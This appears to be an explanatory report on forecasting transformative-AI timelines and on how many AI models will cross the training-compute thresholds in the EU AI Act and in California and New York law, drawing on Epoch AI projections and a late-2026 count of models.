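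Under the old spending default, the single path reaches about 10³³ FLOP at the start of 2036. Lowering that compute requirement by the two-sevenths adjustment brings the date forward to 2032, and switching to the new spending default then brings it to 2029. These dates are rough, but if Hadshar used the model from before the July revision, the anchor may explain less than half of the seven-year shift. The path matches the published median partly by luck, since one path can't reproduce a distribution, but the calculation shows that a large part of the shift could have come from the lower requirement.

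In January 2024, Epoch AI also stopped assuming, in its graphs of the forecast, that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. Removing that assumption makes dates look later, so it can't explain why the median moved earlier.

Rebuilding the old and new versions from the technical appendix would not settle the matter, because the appendix still lists the old distribution for spending growth. Its distribution for algorithmic progress is even older, matching the default that Epoch AI dropped in July 2023. The formula for specialised chips also appears to contain an error, because as printed it applies the full 250x gain from the first year instead of using it as a limit. Convergence Analysis found that a Python notebook released with the Direct Approach did not fully match the interactive model either, probably because the two used different assumptions about the judge and the requirement.

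The median has much more room to move later than earlier, because the model rules out the lowest requirements on the grounds that runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. When Convergence Analysis varied the assumptions about the judge and the length of text, the earliest median it got was 2025. The same floor limits the effect of an even faster spending anchor. Raising growth from 2.96x to 3.5x a year brings the 10³⁰ FLOP date on the single path forward by only about five months, whereas going back to 1.63x delays it by more than two years.

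### When spending responds to AI itself

The growth rate in the Direct Approach model does not depend on how useful AI becomes. The model's author considered this conservative, because AI that expands the economy could speed up investment, chip progress and algorithms together. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, full automation arrives around 2040 by default, but in 2053 if partly automated work does not speed up progress. Removing that feedback delays full automation by about 13 years in his model, which is more than any gap between the anchors on the single path.

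Epoch AI later built a model of this kind, called GATE. In GATE, investment buys more computing, which automates more tasks and raises output, and the extra output funds further investment. The model therefore calculates spending growth instead of taking it from past runs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both GATE and Davidson's model still estimate how much computing transformative AI needs in the same way as Cotra's 2020 report, so they replace the spending anchor but keep much of the uncertainty about that requirement.

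## How many models will cross the compute thresholds written into law

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Regulators who enforce these laws need to know when the first model will cross the threshold and how many will follow. Forecasters can estimate the date of the first crossing from the growth of the largest runs, though models have already crossed the thresholds now in law. To estimate how many will follow, they need the wider sample of significant runs, because the number depends on how much less compute other developers use than the largest run.

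### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can change this threshold as technology develops. GPT-4 was the first model known to exceed it, more than a year before the Act took effect.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and modifications, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. New York also uses 10²⁶, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

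In California, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers, those whose annual revenue including affiliates was above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. For these duties, the number of companies above the threshold matters more than the number of models. But large developers must also produce a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, so the number of models still affects the workload.

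An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Critics had objected to the bill's new liability for harms and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, among other things (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

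The cost condition would have made little difference at first, because almost any model that crossed the compute threshold in 2025 would have met it too. On H100 chips running at 35% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours, or $160 million at $2 an hour.

The shutdown requirement may return. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and require independent testing throughout training and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The disclosure rule would show regulators some of the research computing that a threshold on training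 compute leaves out. These are proposals for the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

### How Epoch AI projected the number of models

The most detailed public projection is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published that May. It first estimates the largest run of each year:

Compute of the largest run = (cluster cost ÷ price per chip) × speed achieved per chip × length of the run

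Cluster cost here means acquisition cost. Epoch AI started from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, roughly the cost of the leading clusters at the time, and assumed growth of about 3x a year, based on the historical trend. It derived that rate by taking the 4.6x annual growth in training compute and removing the parts due to better chips and longer runs, rather than by fitting cost data.

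An H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, and reached 20–60% of its peak speed. Epoch AI projected that speed per dollar would improve by about 1.3x a year. Training runs started at 100 days and lengthened by about 13% a year at first. At $36,000 each, the middle of the price range, $3 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. Running at 40% of their standard peak speed, these would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate for Grok 3 was 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice as much.

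The median scenario reaches a $200 billion cluster by 2030. This doesn't quite fit growth of 3x a year, which would turn $3 billion into more than $700 billion over five years, while reaching $200 billion takes only about 2.3x a year. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI cut the 2030 figure from about $300 billion after checking it against electricity supply. Even after the cut, training all the projected models would take around 50 gigawatts in 2030, about half of the power Epoch AI expected AI data centres to have worldwide.

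To place the other models below the largest run, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model lay above or below it. It then shifted and scaled these distances so that the largest run equalled 1. The resulting distribution has a few models near the top and many far below.

Epoch AI adjusted the top of this distribution so that it contained a chosen number of models with more than 10% of the largest run's compute. The number of such models had grown by 11% a year since 2010, though the trend was weak. The total number of notable models with compute estimates had grown by 18% a year. For each future year, Epoch AI randomly drew that year's projected number of models from the distribution and counted those above the threshold.

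The projection takes the spread of training compute and the number of models from the wider sample, and the growth rate of the whole distribution from the largest runs. It assumes that typical runs grow as fast as the largest ones, apart from the adjustment near the top. If the largest runs grow faster than typical ones, as they did before 2020, fewer models will cross a threshold than projected.

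### From one model to hundreds

Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. The median scenario has 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The first models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear a year later, but their number also passes 100 by 2030.

The low and high scenarios change the budget for the largest run, the number of models near it and the total number of models:

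| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the low scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop expanding, perhaps because AI progress disappoints. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP still rises to 61, because smaller developers keep reaching a level the leaders passed years earlier. The high scenario would need around 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, which Epoch AI considered plausible but unlikely.

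A regulator could face many more models than Epoch AI projected, because the projection counted only notable models. When it was published, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable ones also had compute estimates. Coverage is good near the frontier but worse for models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute. Models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be in that range by 2030 if the largest runs kept growing on trend.

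The definition of a model also affects the count. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. When Epoch AI made its projection, few modifications came close to that threshold, but more modifications will as developers put more compute into post-training.

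### Why the budget matters less than the spread

Epoch AI tested each input by moving it from its lowest value to its highest while holding the others fixed. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP was consistently more sensitive to how compute was spread across models and to the total number of models than to investment in the largest run. Chip speed per dollar and run length had little effect.

As a simplified example, suppose developers release 60 models in a year, spread evenly over the six orders of magnitude of compute below the largest run, with ten in each. If the largest run uses 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 models exceed 10²⁶. Doubling every model's compute puts only three more over that threshold, and multiplying it by 30 adds about 15. Doubling the number of models instead adds 20.

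The distribution is hard to estimate. Epoch AI found no clear trend in its shape, but using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one could change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

The number of models near the largest run strongly affects how many exceed 10²⁶ FLOP at first, but has very little effect by 2030. In 2025, only models near the frontier could exceed that threshold. Epoch AI expects 10²⁶ FLOP to be about average for a notable model by 2030, so the count will then depend mostly on how many models there are.

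Whether spending on the largest runs grows 1.6x or 3x a year matters much less for the number of models above the legal thresholds than for the date of a $233 billion run. The growth rate matters more for high thresholds. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears in 2027 in the high scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the low one, so a regulator setting a threshold there would need a good forecast of the largest budgets.

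Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024 and missed by five models on average. With data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5 on average. This is mildly reassuring, since the second test spans the arrival of large language models. But Epoch AI extrapolated the average compute trend directly in these tests, so they didn't check the investment forecasts. An error of five is also large for a threshold that only a handful of models cross each year.

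### A second forecast

Epoch AI knew of only one other detailed forecast, which had appeared about a month earlier and used the same database of notable models. That forecast gives 90% ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 gives a median of about 140 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at that date, near the top of the other forecast's range.

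In both forecasts, the number of new models above a fixed compute threshold rises every year. They differ on how many models fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The earlier forecast has 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's median assumption of 11 models in 2030, after growth of 11% a year, implies about seven in 2026. Both forecasts start from much the same data, so the twofold difference comes largely from how each models the spread of compute across training runs.

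### The count in late 2026

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It named another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The 33 had appeared in a little over two years, starting with GPT-4. If models above 10²⁶ FLOP accumulated at the same pace, starting with Grok 3, there would be about 33 by spring 2027, not far from Epoch AI's median projection.

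Far fewer models than that have been identified so far. The 2025 list had only two above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, was speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025.

GPT-4.5 shows how uncertain the count is. The list estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its benchmark scores, while an estimate from its training cluster gives about 2 × 10²⁶. California's threshold falls between the two. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly affects a ten-year trend, but it can easily put a single model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

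Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. These figures include post-training. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus fall below 10²⁶, while Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, may be above it.

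Nesov also uses a figure of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0 and doesn't expect a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ until 2027. These figures make the LessWrong estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026 look high, at least for Anthropic. They fit better with Josh You's forecast in Transformer that there will be no pre-training run of that size before 2027.

On a generous count, seven models in these sources exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5. Some may share a base model, and Epoch AI would count those together. OpenAI and Google disclose too little to show whether their newest models exceed the threshold, so the true number is probably higher. Still, reaching 30 by the start of 2027 would require more than 20 others, and the low scenario's figure of about 10 looks closer.

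The most likely reason is the shift towards reinforcement learning, the kind of change that Epoch AI had warned its projection left out. The number of models also did not keep growing as the projection assumed. Stanford HAI found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, although some of that fall may be because smaller models take time to meet the criteria.

The second forecast is harder to judge because it runs to the end of 2028. To reach the bottom of its range for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, developers would have to release about 20 a year from mid-2025, up from about 15 a year before that, which seems achievable. If about seven models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 45 would also take almost 20 a year, a sharp acceleration.

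### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator could keep the number of covered models stable by defining the threshold relative to the largest run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Under the second forecast, the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising, but this rule would cover about 15 new models a year, so the regulator would need roughly constant staff.

But a developer would then have to know how much compute its competitors had used. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, the threshold is a tenth of its compute, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is half of California's threshold. If a company has secretly completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the correct threshold is four times as high. A single exceptional run could also exempt most other developers until they caught up, much as AlphaGo Zero did in Lohn's sample.

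A relative threshold also rises whether or not the models below it are safe. If the largest runs grow 5x a year, a run that just crosses the threshold one year would have only 4% of the compute needed to qualify two years later. A developer could then repeat that run and produce an equally capable model that the threshold no longer covers.

Fixed thresholds have a related weakness, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ FLOP 1.4 to 3.9 years from now. New models just above and just below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time.

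A cost condition like the one in SB 1047 would have raised the threshold, but far more slowly than the compute of the largest runs is growing. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute per dollar improves by 1.49x a year from mid-2025, the same money buys 10²⁶ FLOP by autumn 2026 and almost 5 × 10²⁶ by mid-2030. The cost condition would have started to exempt some models above 10²⁶ FLOP from autumn 2026, although this year's rise in rental prices would have delayed that.

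Anthropic's disclosure makes the weakness of fixed thresholds more pressing. backslashN argues that it is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because capable models may need less compute than those proposals assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. By his rough estimate, training methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, an equally good model would then need about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold in California's and New York's laws.
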